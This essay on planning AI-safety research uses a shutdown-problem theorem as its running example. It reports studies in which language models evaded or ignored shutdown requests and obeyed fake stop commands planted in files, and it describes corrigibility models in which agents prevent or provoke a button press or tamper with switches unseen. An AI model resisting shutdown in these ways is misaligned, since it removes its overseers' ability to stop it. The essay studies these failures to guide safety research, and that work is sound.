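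This treats each check as decisive, but interviews aren't. Someone who says today that their company would accept a slower agent may decide differently when a competitor is about to release a faster one. A "no" is more informative than a "yes", since a company that won't agree to a slower agent in a friendly conversation is unlikely to accept one under pressure. The student should also ask whether the company would use the test if it had already been shown to work on the company's own systems.

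Other writers on managing projects also recommend investigating weak links early. Miranda (2026) teaches students at Stanford "vectoring", which means finding the biggest uncertainty in a project and reducing it first. Glade (2025), in *Focusing on what matters*, gives the example of the Fish Welfare Initiative, a charity that tests the links in its best-guess theory of change on a small scale and expands a programme only after the theory holds up.

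### Does multiplying make everything look unlikely?

*Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates a well-known objection to this kind of calculation with an August 2015 forecast by Nate Silver, who gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to pass and gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and six 50% chances multiply to about 1.6%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages and prediction markets put his chance of nomination at 75%, while Silver's estimates implied at most 25% for the last two.

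Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the underlying mistake the "multiple-stage fallacy". People multiply probabilities that aren't conditional on the earlier stages having gone well, and they overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also tend to choose middling probabilities, so anyone who lists enough stages can make almost anything look improbable, including things that later happen. A motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages. Yudkowsky advises giving up the method entirely because "even Nate Silver couldn't get away with it".

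Each of these faults could easily occur in the student's chain. The student might get the conditioning wrong at link 4, where a developer builds in a property from a theorem about idealised agents, by estimating its probability in isolation as 0.2. The estimate should assume that links 2 and 3 hold. The developer would then already have a test that works on its own systems, so 0.4 is more reasonable. Using 0.2 would halve the product.

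An alternative route can raise the probability of the same link. If the developer refuses, a regulator might require the property. If that happens in a fifth of such cases, link 4 rises from 0.4 to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52, and the product rises from 0.048 to about 0.062. Weiss also thought a programme could work by several routes at once, and recommended following each until the evidence showed that it had no further effects.

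The third fault shows up when the student splits a link. Link 5 contains two conditions: the operators press the switch, and pressing it ends the danger. Probabilities of 0.75 and 0.8 for these conditions give 0.6 for the link, as before. But a student who puts 0.6 on each half out of habit gets 0.36 for the link and 0.029 for the whole chain. The remedy is to estimate the link both whole and in parts, and to work out why if the two estimates disagree.

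One of Yudkowsky's examples of the fallacy was a blog post by jefftk that estimated the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people in the hope of reviving them later, would work. In his reply, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, jefftk (2016) pointed out that his estimates were conditional, that he saw no other route with a significant chance, and that he had wanted cryonics to work. He defended the method by comparing it to how companies estimate how many people will complete a series of steps such as visiting a site, signing up and paying. He wrote that these estimates do fairly well, and much better than guessing the final figure directly. The comparison is weaker for research, because a company can count how many visitors drop out at each step and the student has no such data.

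He did concede that it is very hard to imagine that the earlier steps have succeeded and to revise one's beliefs far enough. The student would have to imagine that a theorem about fixed utility functions has turned out to describe a large neural network, and then revise much of what they believe about AI, perhaps including how seriously developers take theory. The error from revising too little can grow along the chain, since later links have more conditions behind them. A low number at link 4 is therefore weaker evidence of a problem than the same number at link 2. At 0.5, link 4 would no longer be the weakest, but in the example above it would still be worth investigating first because it takes so little effort to check.

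Multiplying probabilities can also correct the opposite error, since someone who thinks each link in a chain is "fairly likely" can easily conclude that the whole chain is too. In *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem*, van Gelder (2016) discusses Yudkowsky's analysis as a possible explanation of why people allegedly fail to multiply probabilities along a chain of independent events.

In the student's case, even 0.048 is probably too high. *11 heuristics for choosing (alignment) research projects* (Orpheus16 and danesherbs, 2023) lists questions that Dane Sherburn, a former MATS scholar, uses to compare projects. One is whether he can estimate how many "microdooms" a project would avert, where a microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe. A commenter thought that more than one microdoom sounded like a lot for a solo project. If only one in a hundred of the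 agents the student worries about would otherwise have caused such a catastrophe, a 4.8% chance of stopping it would still be worth 480 microdooms. The most likely explanation for such a high figure is that the chain leaves something out, such as the chance that the developer would have solved the problem without the theorem. Glade lists paying too little attention to what would have happened anyway as a common pitfall.

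The product is therefore a poor forecast, and a student who reports it to two decimal places has misunderstood it. But if a critic gives link 2 a probability of 0.05 and the student gave it 0.5, they have found what they disagree about, and an experiment could help settle it.

### When the project came first

A tidy chain may still be a rationalisation. A student who already wants to prove a theorem can look for a decision-maker who would need it, then for a harm that decision-maker could prevent. If the student then writes the chain in reverse, from harm to research, it looks just like honest backchaining. Effective Thesis recommends backchaining partly because it makes wishful thinking less likely, but that benefit is lost if the writer has already chosen the research.

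The student's fourth step adds an assumption in half a sentence. The release team needs to know whether this agent will leave its switch alone, "including in situations they can't test beforehand". Without that last phrase, the obvious thing to deliver is an experiment in which someone gives the agent a task, arranges a shutdown that would interrupt it, and records what the agent does. The theorem is the natural choice only if experiments can't cover the situations that matter, for instance because a capable agent behaves well whenever it suspects a test. That may be true, but the case for the theorem depends on it, and the student assumed it because the project needed it.

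Aird gives a cruder example. Someone wants to reduce existential risk, observes that nuclear weapons contribute to it, and decides to study French disarmament movements because they live in France. Each step follows loosely from the one before, but France's arsenal isn't one of the biggest contributors to that risk.

Sherburn first asks whether he can tell himself a "believable story" in which the project reduces the risk. That question won't catch this kind of mistake, because people can usually find a believable story for work they already like. He asks a better question when he imagines the possible results and checks whether any of them would change his mind. The student can also write the first four steps without mentioning the theorem, give them to a colleague, and ask what research would help most. If the colleague suggests experiments but no theorem, the student has to explain what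 the experiments would miss.

Fellows who write the plan after choosing a project have an obvious reason to avoid such exercises. ODI's *Theories of Change* (2015), a paper on development aid, argues more generally that no new tool can by itself fix institutional incentives that hinder learning. It offers only the hope that the method can create a small space for critical reflection.

Starting with the project can make sense in fields that don't yet agree on their basic problems. Effective Thesis suggests reasoning forwards from the research in these fields, because it is hard to predict which questions will matter. It draws on Allan Dafoe's distinction between a "product model", in which funders pay for an answer to a particular question, and an "asset model", in which research builds expertise and a community able to respond to many possible futures. A theorist of idealised agents could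 reasonably appeal to the asset model. The plan should then explain how the research would build useful expertise, rather than claim that a developer will use the theorem. It should also state the assumptions behind that explanation, such as that people trained on utility functions will still be useful if the problem turns out to involve something else.

### A vague chain and a checkable one

Charity Entrepreneurship describes a research organisation whose unwritten theory amounts to reviewing the literature, finding insights that seem useful and publishing them. The student's equivalent might read:

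> Advanced AI agents may resist being switched off. This project will prove when an agent accepts shutdown, which will help developers build safer systems.

Nothing in this example is false, but no observation could count against it. EA Forum's *Theory of change* says that a good chain makes clear who acts at each step, what evidence and assumptions the step rests on, and how confident the writer is. The example leaves out almost all of this. "Help developers" also combines several separate events, because developers have to receive the result, understand it, value it and use it.

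Effective Thesis tries to show how to improve a vague chain, using the example of a student who wants to work on interpretability because AI safety is important. In the better version, the student compares safety protocols and works with a named company to influence its internal policies. This chain includes a decision-maker, but it describes a different project, so it doesn't show a student who wants to stay with interpretability how to write a chain for that work. The best version adds that the student will gain skills and connections even if the company ignores the findings. Aird also thinks that much of the value of early research often comes through the researcher's own later work. But nearly any project teaches something, so this benefit doesn't justify the student's choice unless the plan explains why another project would teach less.

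The theorem itself can have a better chain without becoming a different project:

> The project aims to stop developers from releasing an agent that would disable its off switch. By June, the student will prove a condition under which an agent with a fixed utility function leaves the switch alone, however likely its operators are to press it. The proof is useful only if trained agents behave roughly as if they were maximising a fixed utility function (about 50% likely). To check this, the student will vary the penalty for disabling the switch in a simulated task and record how often three existing agents disable it. If the penalty makes no difference, the student will stop work on the proof. The result is meant for the people who approve releases at large developers. The student will ask five of them this month what delay or loss of performance they would accept for such a guarantee. If they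 would accept none, the project needs a regulator who would require the guarantee. The plan doesn't cover several agents acting together, or operators who don't want to press the switch.

Someone who doubts this plan can say which sentence they doubt, and two of the doubts can be tested. If existing agents ignore the cost, the theorem has a serious problem, but if they respond to it, that doesn't show that a more capable agent trained differently would.

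The last sentence of the plan follows advice from Weiss, who warned that a theory may be impossible to test unless its authors state both what they are assuming and what they are not. An applicant for funding has more reason to delete this sentence than any other in the plan. Weiss saw the same temptation in community programmes, where shrewd participants "do not always want to put all their cards on the table" because a stated assumption is easier to attack.

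## In which world would the result be useless?

A theory of change describes how a project's success would matter, so a student who writes one mostly thinks about how the theorem would help. Another method is to assume that the project succeeds completely and then describe the most likely world in which this changes nothing.

Each part of the instruction rules out an easy answer. "Completely" means that the proof is correct, clear and finished on schedule, so the student can't answer that the mathematics was too hard. "Most likely" rules out improbable scenarios, such as an asteroid strike. "Changes nothing" means that the harm happens or doesn't happen exactly as it would have if the student had worked on something else.

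*The Heilmeier Catechism*, a list of eight questions by a former director of DARPA, the American defence research agency, includes a well-known, friendlier version of this question: "If you are successful, what difference will it make?" As with the X-risk sheet's request for a scenario, an applicant can answer by choosing the most flattering future. In the useless-world test, the applicant must instead describe a future in which the result would make no difference.

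The student can answer this roughly with the probabilities already invented for the theory of change. If the project succeeds, link 1, the proof, holds. The chain then breaks first at link 2 with probability 0.5, at link 3 with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, at link 4 with probability 0.15 and at link 5 with probability 0.04. With the remaining probability of 0.06, the theorem prevents the harm. Link 4, where the developer has to accept the cost, is the least likely to hold, but the chain usually breaks before link 4. The most likely break is at link 2, where trained agents turn out not to behave like maximisers of a fixed utility function.

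The description should have people in it. For example:

> In 2029 the paper is well known. The leading agents accept shutdown in some tasks and resist it in others, depending on the wording of the request, so nobody can say what u and s are. The engineers who test these agents cite the theorem but use a different method.

### Five ways to succeed to no effect

In the best world where the theorem is useless, developers solve the problem without it. They catch an early agent disabling its switch, change its training and try again, and the fix keeps working as agents improve. Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, thinks people would probably survive in worlds like this because they could see problems and correct them. The student can't discover this possibility by checking the chain, because all five links could hold even if the switch would have worked without the theorem.

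AI systems might also do the research. In an optimistic story from *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, developers create AI agents as trustworthy as the best people alive and direct them to solve the remaining problems of aligning much stronger systems. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith thinks there is a real chance of automating this work safely, but also many ways to fail. How soon AI could finish the research depends partly on the topic. *Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs* classes most theoretical work on understanding intelligence as "more serial", meaning that adding workers speeds it up less. It estimates that alignment research could be automated in about 2031, on the naive assumption that this is as hard as replacing the coding staff of an AGI project. By that estimate, a two-year proof begun in late 2026 would be finished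 before AI could do the work, but a ten-year programme wouldn't.

The agents in the theorem may also never exist. In *The Shortest Path Between Scylla and Charybdis*, Ruthenis gives research on idealised agents as a controversial example of work that could be too abstract. Real AGI might resemble such an agent so loosely that the theory yields no useful information, in which case studying language models would have been better. The engineers of 2029 are in this position. One reader suggested that someone who could demonstrably align one kind of AI would have a decent chance of persuading people to build that kind. Another replied that this would start a race with the kinds already in the lead, and that few people would try to build the safer kind if it looked certain to lose. The theorem could therefore be useful even if nobody currently plans to build a utility maximiser, but only if a company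 could build one without falling far behind.

The theorem could also describe the right agent but come too late, when the developer has already trained the agent and would have to start again to change how it responds to shutdown. Whether a project finishes too late depends on how fast AI advances as well as how fast the student works. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares futures in which AI research and development becomes fully automatic by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. A student who starts a two-year proof in October 2026 would finish ten months after the end of 2027 but seven years before the end of 2035.

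Sometimes the paper reaches the right people in time and they don't act on it. The release team may accept the argument, but the guarantee would slow its agent down and a rival is about to launch. Or the team may not be able to judge the argument. Wentworth imagines a medieval lord whose enemy is making gunpowder. One AI adviser tells him that the powder will explode, and another tells him that the enemy is performing a ceremony to see from afar. The lord doesn't know enough to tell which is wrong. An executive has much the same problem when one expert calls an agent unsafe because of a theorem about utility functions and another calls the theorem irrelevant.

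Finally, the switch can work without preventing the harm. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator for the garage. The generator works and the plans go online, but nobody has asked whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb. An agent that satisfied the student's theorem could have produced those plans, and being able to switch it off wouldn't help once they were public. Harm can also build up too slowly to prompt anyone to use the switch. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and a test would have had to run for decades at large scale to reveal its damage.

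The remedy depends on which reason applies. If developers would solve the problem anyway, a better theorem won't help. If the result would come too late, the student could prove a weaker one in three months. If nobody would adopt it, the student could look for a guarantee that is easier to adopt or a regulator willing to require one. The other two reasons are about the question itself, so the student may have to rewrite it for a different threat model.

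### How the test differs from a premortem

The useless-world test resembles the *premortem*, an exercise that the psychologist Gary Klein developed to find weaknesses in a plan before anyone carries it out. NWS's *The Pre‐Mortem*, a short guide for the US National Weather Service, sets out the procedure from Klein's 2003 book *The Power of Intuition*:

1. The team members learn the plan, then set aside about an hour.
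2. The leader pretends to look into a crystal ball and sees that the plan has ended in a complete and embarrassing disaster. The ball is too cheap to show why.
3. Each person takes three minutes to write down every reason they can think of.
4. Everyone in turn reads out one reason, and a facilitator writes it on a whiteboard. They continue until nobody has anything left.
5. The team deals with the two or three most worrying items and schedules another meeting for the rest.
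6. Every three or four months, the team takes out the list again to look for problems that may be emerging.

According to Klein, this works because people who merely ask what could go wrong still assume the plan will succeed, which restricts their thinking. They also keep their doubts to themselves. In a 2022 class that McDermott (2023) attended, Klein gave the audience time to read the agenda and asked for comments, but nobody had any. When he then asked who had silently questioned it, hands went up, including McDermott's. The version McDermott recommends takes less than half an hour and ends with participants spending two minutes writing down what they could do to make a fiasco less likely. Participants also have to go beyond answers such as "budget, time, or management".

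In a premortem, a team imagines that its project has failed, while in the useless-world test it imagines that the project has succeeded and made no difference. The two exercises therefore turn up different problems. McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* describes a technology company that held a premortem on a data-analysis system for an aviation programme. The biggest problems the team found were getting resources and approval from senior managers, and overcoming resistance from people who would have to learn a new system. These problems could have stopped the company from delivering a working system that people used, but they would not explain why such a system might turn out to be pointless.

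In the same way, the student's premortem would probably turn up an intractable proof, a mentor who leaves and a competitor who publishes first. A team could count "nobody's decision changed" as a failure, but this is unlikely because they imagine a crystal ball showing an embarrassing disaster, and a correct theorem that changes nothing doesn't embarrass anyone. The student publishes it, other theorists cite it, and a funder may pay for follow-up work.

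One variant of the premortem is closer to the useless-world test. Farnam Street describes splitting a team into two groups, one that imagines a disaster and one that imagines a great success. But the second group explains why the success occurred, whereas the useless-world test is about what happened afterwards.

A team can still borrow most of Klein's procedure. The leader asks everyone to imagine that the proof is correct and the paper has won a prize, but the catastrophe has happened exactly as it would have without the paper. Everyone then spends three minutes writing down why the paper made no difference. "Developers ignored it" is as vague as "budget", so the leader should ask which developers ignored it and what they did instead. The leader then repeats the exercise for a future in which there was no catastrophe, for reasons unrelated to the paper. Otherwise, people will overlook worlds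 in which developers solve the problem themselves. Since Klein's procedure relies on the different experiences of the people in the room, the student should invite someone with a different threat model.

### Four worlds and two questions

Almost every project is useless in some world, so finding such a world isn't a reason to stop. The decision depends on how likely that world is and what else the student could do. Suppose that instead of working on the switch-off theorem, the student could study the more general question of how people can tell when an AI system is interfering with an attempt to stop it. The table gives each project a score for complete success in each of four worlds, using numbers invented for this comparison.

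| World | Probability | Switch-off theorem | Detecting interference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Sudden leader*: one agent with a fixed utility function gets far ahead, too fast for a second attempt | 0.2 | 10 | 3 |
| *Gradual rivals*: several agents of similar strength improve over years, and developers learn from mistakes | 0.4 | 1 | 3 |
| *Shifting goals*: agents' aims change with the task, so no utility function describes them | 0.3 | 0 | 3 |
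| *Unused switch*: AI does gradual harm and nobody tries to stop it | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The expected score is the sum of each probability times the score in that world:

theorem: 0.2 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.4

detection: 0.2 × 3 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7

Detection is slightly ahead. But if a colleague gives the worlds probabilities of 0.3, 0.35, 0.25 and 0.1, the theorem scores 3.35 and detection still scores 2.7. Detection's total stays the same because it scores equally in the first three worlds, whose probabilities still add up to 0.9. The theorem gets most of its score from the sudden-leader world. If the extra probability for that world comes equally from gradual rivals and shifting goals, the two projects tie when its probability reaches about 0.23. That is a change of about three percentage points, and nobody can estimate the future of AI that precisely. The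 ranking is just as sensitive to the scores, since the theorem would also catch up if it were worth 11.5 instead of 10 in its best world.

The table therefore can't settle which project is better, but it can show which uncertainty is worth reducing. Suppose the student could learn for certain whether the sudden leader is the real future. With probability 0.2 the answer is yes, and the student chooses the theorem for a score of 10. Otherwise the student chooses detection, which contributes 0.4 × 3 + 0.3 × 3 = 2.1 to the expected score. The total is 0.2 × 10 + 2.1 = 4.1, or 1.4 more than the student could expect without the information. The same calculation for the other worlds gives:

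| What the student learns | Expected score afterwards | Gain over 2.7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether the future has a sudden leader | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Whether it has gradual rivals | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Whether it has shifting goals | 3.3 | 0.6 |
| Whether it has an unused switch | 2.7 | 0 |

No experiment will establish that there will be a sudden leader, because that world combines several assumptions, but the student can examine each assumption separately. The sudden-leader world differs from the shifting-goals world in whether trained agents have anything like a fixed utility function, which the student can begin testing on existing agents. It differs from the gradual-rivals world in the speed of progress, and evidence about that comes mostly from waiting.

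The last row is zero because both projects are worthless if operators don't want to press the switch. The student's whole chain depends on their willingness, but learning about it wouldn't change the choice between these two projects. The calculation only compares projects the student has thought of, though, and a third could change the result. If the student added a study of what would make a company stop a profitable agent, and this were worth 5 in the unused-switch world and nothing elsewhere, learning whether that world is real would be worth 0.5.

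It also leaves out the chance of finishing. If the student would have an 80% chance of succeeding with the theorem but only a 60% chance with detection, the theorem would score 1.92 and detection 1.62, putting the theorem ahead again.

### Is it reasonable to work for an unlikely world?

More than four-fifths of the theorem's score comes from a world with a probability of only 0.2, so a student who chooses the theorem is planning for something that probably won't happen.

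Wentworth gives an argument for working on unlikely worlds, although he doesn't present the worlds he focuses on as unlikely. Engineers normally try a design, see what goes wrong and improve it. If this works for AI, people probably survive, so someone who wants to reduce the risk should mostly focus on worlds where it doesn't work. Suppose it works with probability 0.8, and a project raises the chance of survival by only 0.1 percentage points in those worlds, because survival is already likely there, but by a full point in the others. The expected gain is then 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 points from the likely worlds and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 points from the unlikely ones.

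Wentworth's argument also makes the "no second chance" assumption less dependent on a fast takeoff. He describes a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers make the software fail silently, so the dashboard improves but the customers are no better off. He thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains an AI on people's judgments of its behaviour, has the same fault. It rewards behaviour that looks good, so it may fix some problems while making the rest harder to see. A developer who penalises every attempt to disable the switch might end up with an agent that tampers with it only where nobody looks. Progress could then be gradual, with years of apparent success, and the developer would still have no useful second attempt.

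But trial and error can be partly possible. Feedback can be slow or incomplete, and researchers can sometimes restate a problem to test small versions of it. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), a reply to Wentworth's essay, considers whether developers could start with a fairly powerful AI that mostly accepts correction in familiar situations and carefully iterate towards one that accepts it fully. The reply describes trying to build a superintelligence of this kind as reckless and likely to fail, but still takes the possibility seriously. If such iteration could work, the theorem adds less than it seems to. Research without feedback is also more likely to go wrong, so research may be least likely to succeed in the world where success would matter most.

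In a rough research note, Forethought compares how much a given effort could achieve in different scenarios, which it calls "leverage". It discusses the common view that efforts have the most leverage if timelines are very short, because fewer people prepare for that case and the danger is greater. But longer timelines give people more time to gather money and researchers and to understand the problem. Forethought also estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be 30–50% more valuable if full automation of AI research came by 2035 than if it came by 2027. At the upper end of that range, an effort that could cut takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario would have to cut it by more than 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to have more leverage there.

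The answer depends on the person. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers who can start immediately should focus on short timelines, and that funders have more leverage on medium ones. A student who needs two years to finish a proof can't use it to affect what happens in 2027, however much the result is needed.

Researchers in a field can also plan for different worlds. Suppose a second researcher on the same question adds half as much as the first. Once someone is working on detection, another person there adds 1.35, while the theorem is still worth 2.4. A reader of *The Shortest Path Between Scylla and Charybdis* argued that an uncertain researcher should work out a good distribution of the field's effort, then look for directions that have too little. Ruthenis replied that neglect isn't enough, since hardly anyone studies the Bible for insights into alignment either,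 and that a small contribution to a crowded but correct approach could be worth more. The reader answered that some directions should get no effort, so they don't count as neglected.

The main argument against working for unlikely worlds is that people rarely stop at one unlikely assumption. Yudkowsky made this point in "Death with Dignity" (2022), a very pessimistic post about humanity's chances. In his account, people meet an unpleasant fact, decide that they are doomed if it is true, and carry on as if it were false. They do this again with other facts, usually without keeping count, and soon they are planning for a world that has almost no chance of being real. He wrote that if there were a sound argument for staking everything on one improbable assumption, a person could use it only once.

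The arithmetic supports him, because an assumption with probability q is worth making only if it makes the work at least 1/q times as valuable. At q = 0.2, the work has to be five times as valuable. With two independent assumptions at that probability it has to be 25 times as valuable, and with three, 125 times. But as with the links of a theory of change, each probability has to be conditional on the earlier assumptions. If a fast takeoff has a probability of 0.2, and a single leader has a probability of 0.2 in general but 0.7 after a fast takeoff, the probability of both is 0.14 rather than 0.04. Assumptions that tend to come true together therefore reduce the work's expected value by less than their separate probabilities suggest.

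Ladish, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, shares much of Yudkowsky's strategy but prefers a comparison with the card game Magic: The Gathering. A losing player works out which cards, or "outs", could still win the game and plays as if one of them will come. Ladish distinguishes "comfortable improbabilities" from things that have to work to avoid extinction. Any successful plan probably needs several things to go right, so he thinks it is legitimate to work on one of them even if the others look unlikely.

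Commenters objected that a Magic player can know the outs, while nobody knows all the ways AI might go well. Someone who treats the one out they can see as the only one may damage other outs without noticing. One commenter added that people usually make this assumption implicitly, because they fail to ask whether anyone else might find another approach. Ladish agreed that finding outs is very hard and said he didn't know of any. He was working on things an out might require.

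Planning for an unlikely world is therefore defensible when the plan needs only one unlikely assumption, or a few that tend to come true together, and the work would matter much more if they held. It also helps if other people are covering the likelier worlds. It is a bad idea when the researcher adopted the assumption only because the project needs it, or when acting on it would do damage if it were false. Proving a theorem about an off switch would mostly waste the student's time if the assumption were false, while sabotaging a laboratory in the belief that nothing else could work would do serious harm if that belief were wrong.

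Wentworth's argument supports the student's assumption of "no second chance", since research done in advance matters more when developers can't learn from their mistakes. It also partly supports "one agent", at least if the reason is a fast takeoff. An off switch can prevent a disaster only if its operators want to press it, so their willingness resembles the things that Ladish says have to work. Neither argument supports the fixed utility function, which mainly makes the proof easier and doesn't make the danger greater or the research more urgent. If the planned experiment on three existing agents finds no sign of a fixed utility function, the student can't justify the project by pointing out how much the theorem would matter if agents had one.

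## Does the problem still make sense under a different threat model?

A student whose question matters only in an unlikely world doesn't have to abandon it. Sometimes one or two words tie the question to that world, and the student can replace them. To find those words, the student keeps the problem statement fixed and changes the threat model around it:

1. Write down the problem statement.
2. Change one respect of the threat model, such as the number of leading systems, and leave the others alone.
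3. Check whether every word in the statement still refers to something definite. Then imagine having a correct answer, and check whether it would change what anyone does.
4. Record the result. The problem *survives* if it passes both checks as it stands. It *changes* if it passes only after the student replaces a few words. It *disappears* if the only useful question left needs different methods.
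5. Underline the words that failed, find the symbols that stand for them in the mathematics, then undo the change and try another.

Rewording the question while imagining the new world hides the assumption that the old wording contained. Another easy mistake is to change several things at once. For example, "slow progress with many competing developers" combines two changes that affect the switch-off question differently.

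The student's question was "under what conditions does a single agent maximising a fixed utility function let its operators switch it off?" The completed record might look like this:

| Change to the threat model | Result | What carried the assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Progress is slow | Survives | No word; the formula contains only one decision |
| Many developers run agents of similar strength | Changes | "a single agent", "its operators" |
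| Training produces agents with no explicit utility function | Changes | "maximising a fixed utility function" |
| People lose influence gradually | Disappears | "let" |
| A small group controls the switch and intends harm | Changes | "its operators" |

### Slow progress, then many developers

Suppose progress is slow but one developer still leads. Every word of the question refers to something, and the developer would still want the answer. But the formula c ≥ p(u − s) describes a single decision, as if there were one final deployment. If progress is slow, the developer releases a series of agents, each somewhat more capable than the last, and can learn from each one. The student can make this explicit:

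> If this year's agent lets its operators switch it off, under what conditions will next year's more capable agent do so too?

A more capable agent can probably achieve more by staying on, which raises u, and find easier ways to disable the switch, which lowers c. Suppose p is 0.1 and u − s is 50. The safeguard then works only if c is at least 5, so a c of 8 is enough. If u − s doubles to 100 for the next agent, c has to be at least 10, and the same safeguard fails even though the agent's goal hasn't changed. The student can still work on this as a theorist and compare the predictions with a new agent every year.

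Suppose instead that ten developers run agents of similar strength. With invented numbers, each agent adds one percentage point to the probability of a catastrophe that would cost every developer 1,000, and switching off an agent costs its developer 50 in lost business. A developer who switches off alone saves 10 and loses 50. If all ten switch off, each saves 100 and loses 50. They would all be better off if everyone switched off, but none has a reason to do it alone. The student could choose p in the earlier formula, but here it depends on what nine other companies do.

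The assumption of "a single agent" fails too. If a rival's agent or a copy will keep pursuing the same goal, an agent loses little by being switched off, so s is close to u and the inequality holds easily. The agent passes the student's test because switching it off achieves almost nothing.

> When several developers run agents of similar strength, which of them has a reason to switch off its own agent while the others keep running, and what would give the rest a reason to do the same?

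The original question is still part of this one, since the agent has to comply once somebody decides to press the switch. But the harder part is now a problem in game theory and regulation, and a student trained to study single agents may not be the right person to work on it.

### Learned systems with no utility function

Next, the student goes back to one developer and supposes that the agent is a trained neural network. Nobody wrote a utility function into it, and its behaviour may not fit one. In that case u and s don't refer to anything. One remedy is to leave out the agent's reasons and keep its behaviour:

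> How often, and in which circumstances, does a trained agent stop when its operators tell it to?

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) measured this for seven language models. They inserted a request to stop at various points in records of agents working on software tasks, and gave the models a way to check the request's digital signature. Across three collections of tasks, the models failed to comply 0.8%, 1.4% and 3.6% of the time. Qwen 3.8 27B failed in 0.9% of tests in one collection and 11.7% in another, so a single failure rate for it would be misleading. The wording of the request also mattered. When it mentioned that the budget was nearly used up, Kimi K3 responded in one test by hurrying: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

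The experiment also exposed an assumption in the student's formula, that the agent always knows it was the operators who pressed the switch. A language model receives text and has to work out who sent it. In runs without the signature check, most models ignored genuine requests more often, and Fable 5's failures on command-line tasks rose from 0% to 23%. In the same condition, Biyani and colleagues hid fake requests in files that the agents had to read. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rarely ignored genuine requests, stopped for 26 of the 32 fake ones. Qwen stopped for none of them, but it also ignored nearly half of the genuine requests on these tasks.

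These results come from ordinary programming work, and in two of the three collections the models answered from a recorded history without running any commands, so they are weak evidence about an agent that could gain a great deal by staying on. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad raises a similar objection to an earlier experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, who told thirteen models, partway through a list of maths problems, that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of the most capable models got round the shutdown in 88 to 95% of runs. But a DeepMind team later found that three leading models stopped doing this once the instructions explained how to comply. Thorstad points out that no model in the original experiment was about to cause serious harm, and some may not have understood what the experimenters wanted. The restated question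 should therefore specify a clear request, and probably also what the agent stands to lose.

### Gradual loss of influence

Suppose no AI system ever resists being switched off. Offices, courts and suppliers hand over one task after another to these systems. After twenty years, few people know how to do the work themselves, and decisions that used to depend on public consent no longer do. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, in which small disruptions add up until society can't recover, allows for such a future.

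The student's inequality holds for every one of these systems, but that doesn't help anyone. The word "let" implies that the obstacle to shutdown is inside the agent, whereas here the obstacle is what people would lose by pressing the switch. The formula includes the agent's loss from shutdown but not its operators' loss.

> Under what conditions can people take back work that they have handed over to AI systems, at a cost they would accept?

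The more accurate entry here is "disappears" rather than "changed". This question still involves switching something off, but shared methods are better evidence than shared vocabulary that a problem is still the same. An analysis of an agent's incentives contributes almost nothing to this question, and an economist or a political scientist could start on it without reading the student's work.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), the paper that introduced the shutdown problem, describes a small version of this difficulty. In its example, an agent has begun to construct a building when someone presses its shutdown button. If the agent drops the controls of its heavy machinery at once, it may endanger people nearby. If it has to take down everything it started, parts of the agent must keep running for hours or days. The paper concludes that even defining "shut down" is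 difficult. The problem is much larger when the unfinished work is a country's food distribution.

### A small group that controls the switch

In this alternative, a few people use a powerful agent to seize power or attack others. The agent obeys them completely, and they control the switch. "Its operators" still refers to specific people, but the question was based on the assumption that they would want to prevent the harm.

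> Under what conditions can anyone stop an agent when the people who control its switch don't want to?

Answering the original question could make this situation worse, because an agent that reliably obeys its operators is a more dependable weapon. A signature check has the same weakness, because it helps the agent recognise whoever holds a particular key, and that person may have stolen it or may be planning a coup. But if the designers also let outsiders stop the agent, saboteurs can interrupt useful work, as they could with the planted requests. The restated problem therefore includes deciding who should be able to stop the agent and for what reasons, which more mathematics about the agent alone won't settle.

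### How much of the published theory carries over

The student's toy formula is easy to criticise, so the same changes are worth applying to the main papers on switching off. These papers use better mathematics, but their results also depend on what they formalise and what they leave out.

Soares and colleagues call an agent *corrigible* if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. Their model has three steps: the agent acts, the programmers press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent has one utility function, U_N, for normal operation and another, U_S, that rewards shutting down. If the reward for shutting down is too small, the agent has a reason to prevent the press. If the reward is too large, the agent has a reason to cause the press, perhaps by doing something alarming.

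They examine a repair called *utility indifference*. If someone presses the button, the agent receives U_S plus a correction that depends on its first action, a:

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a].

The correction makes the two cases equally good in expectation. In the student's notation, it raises s to equal u, so the condition becomes c ≥ 0. This holds for any switch that isn't a nuisance to the agent, however likely the operators are to press it.

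The repair has serious side effects. Suppose the agent expects a utility of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, for an average of 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The agent then expects a utility of 10 when the button isn't pressed, and the correction gives it the same amount when the arm presses the button, so the agent builds the arm. The agent also won't give up even a little utility to make sure that the machines it builds can be switched off.

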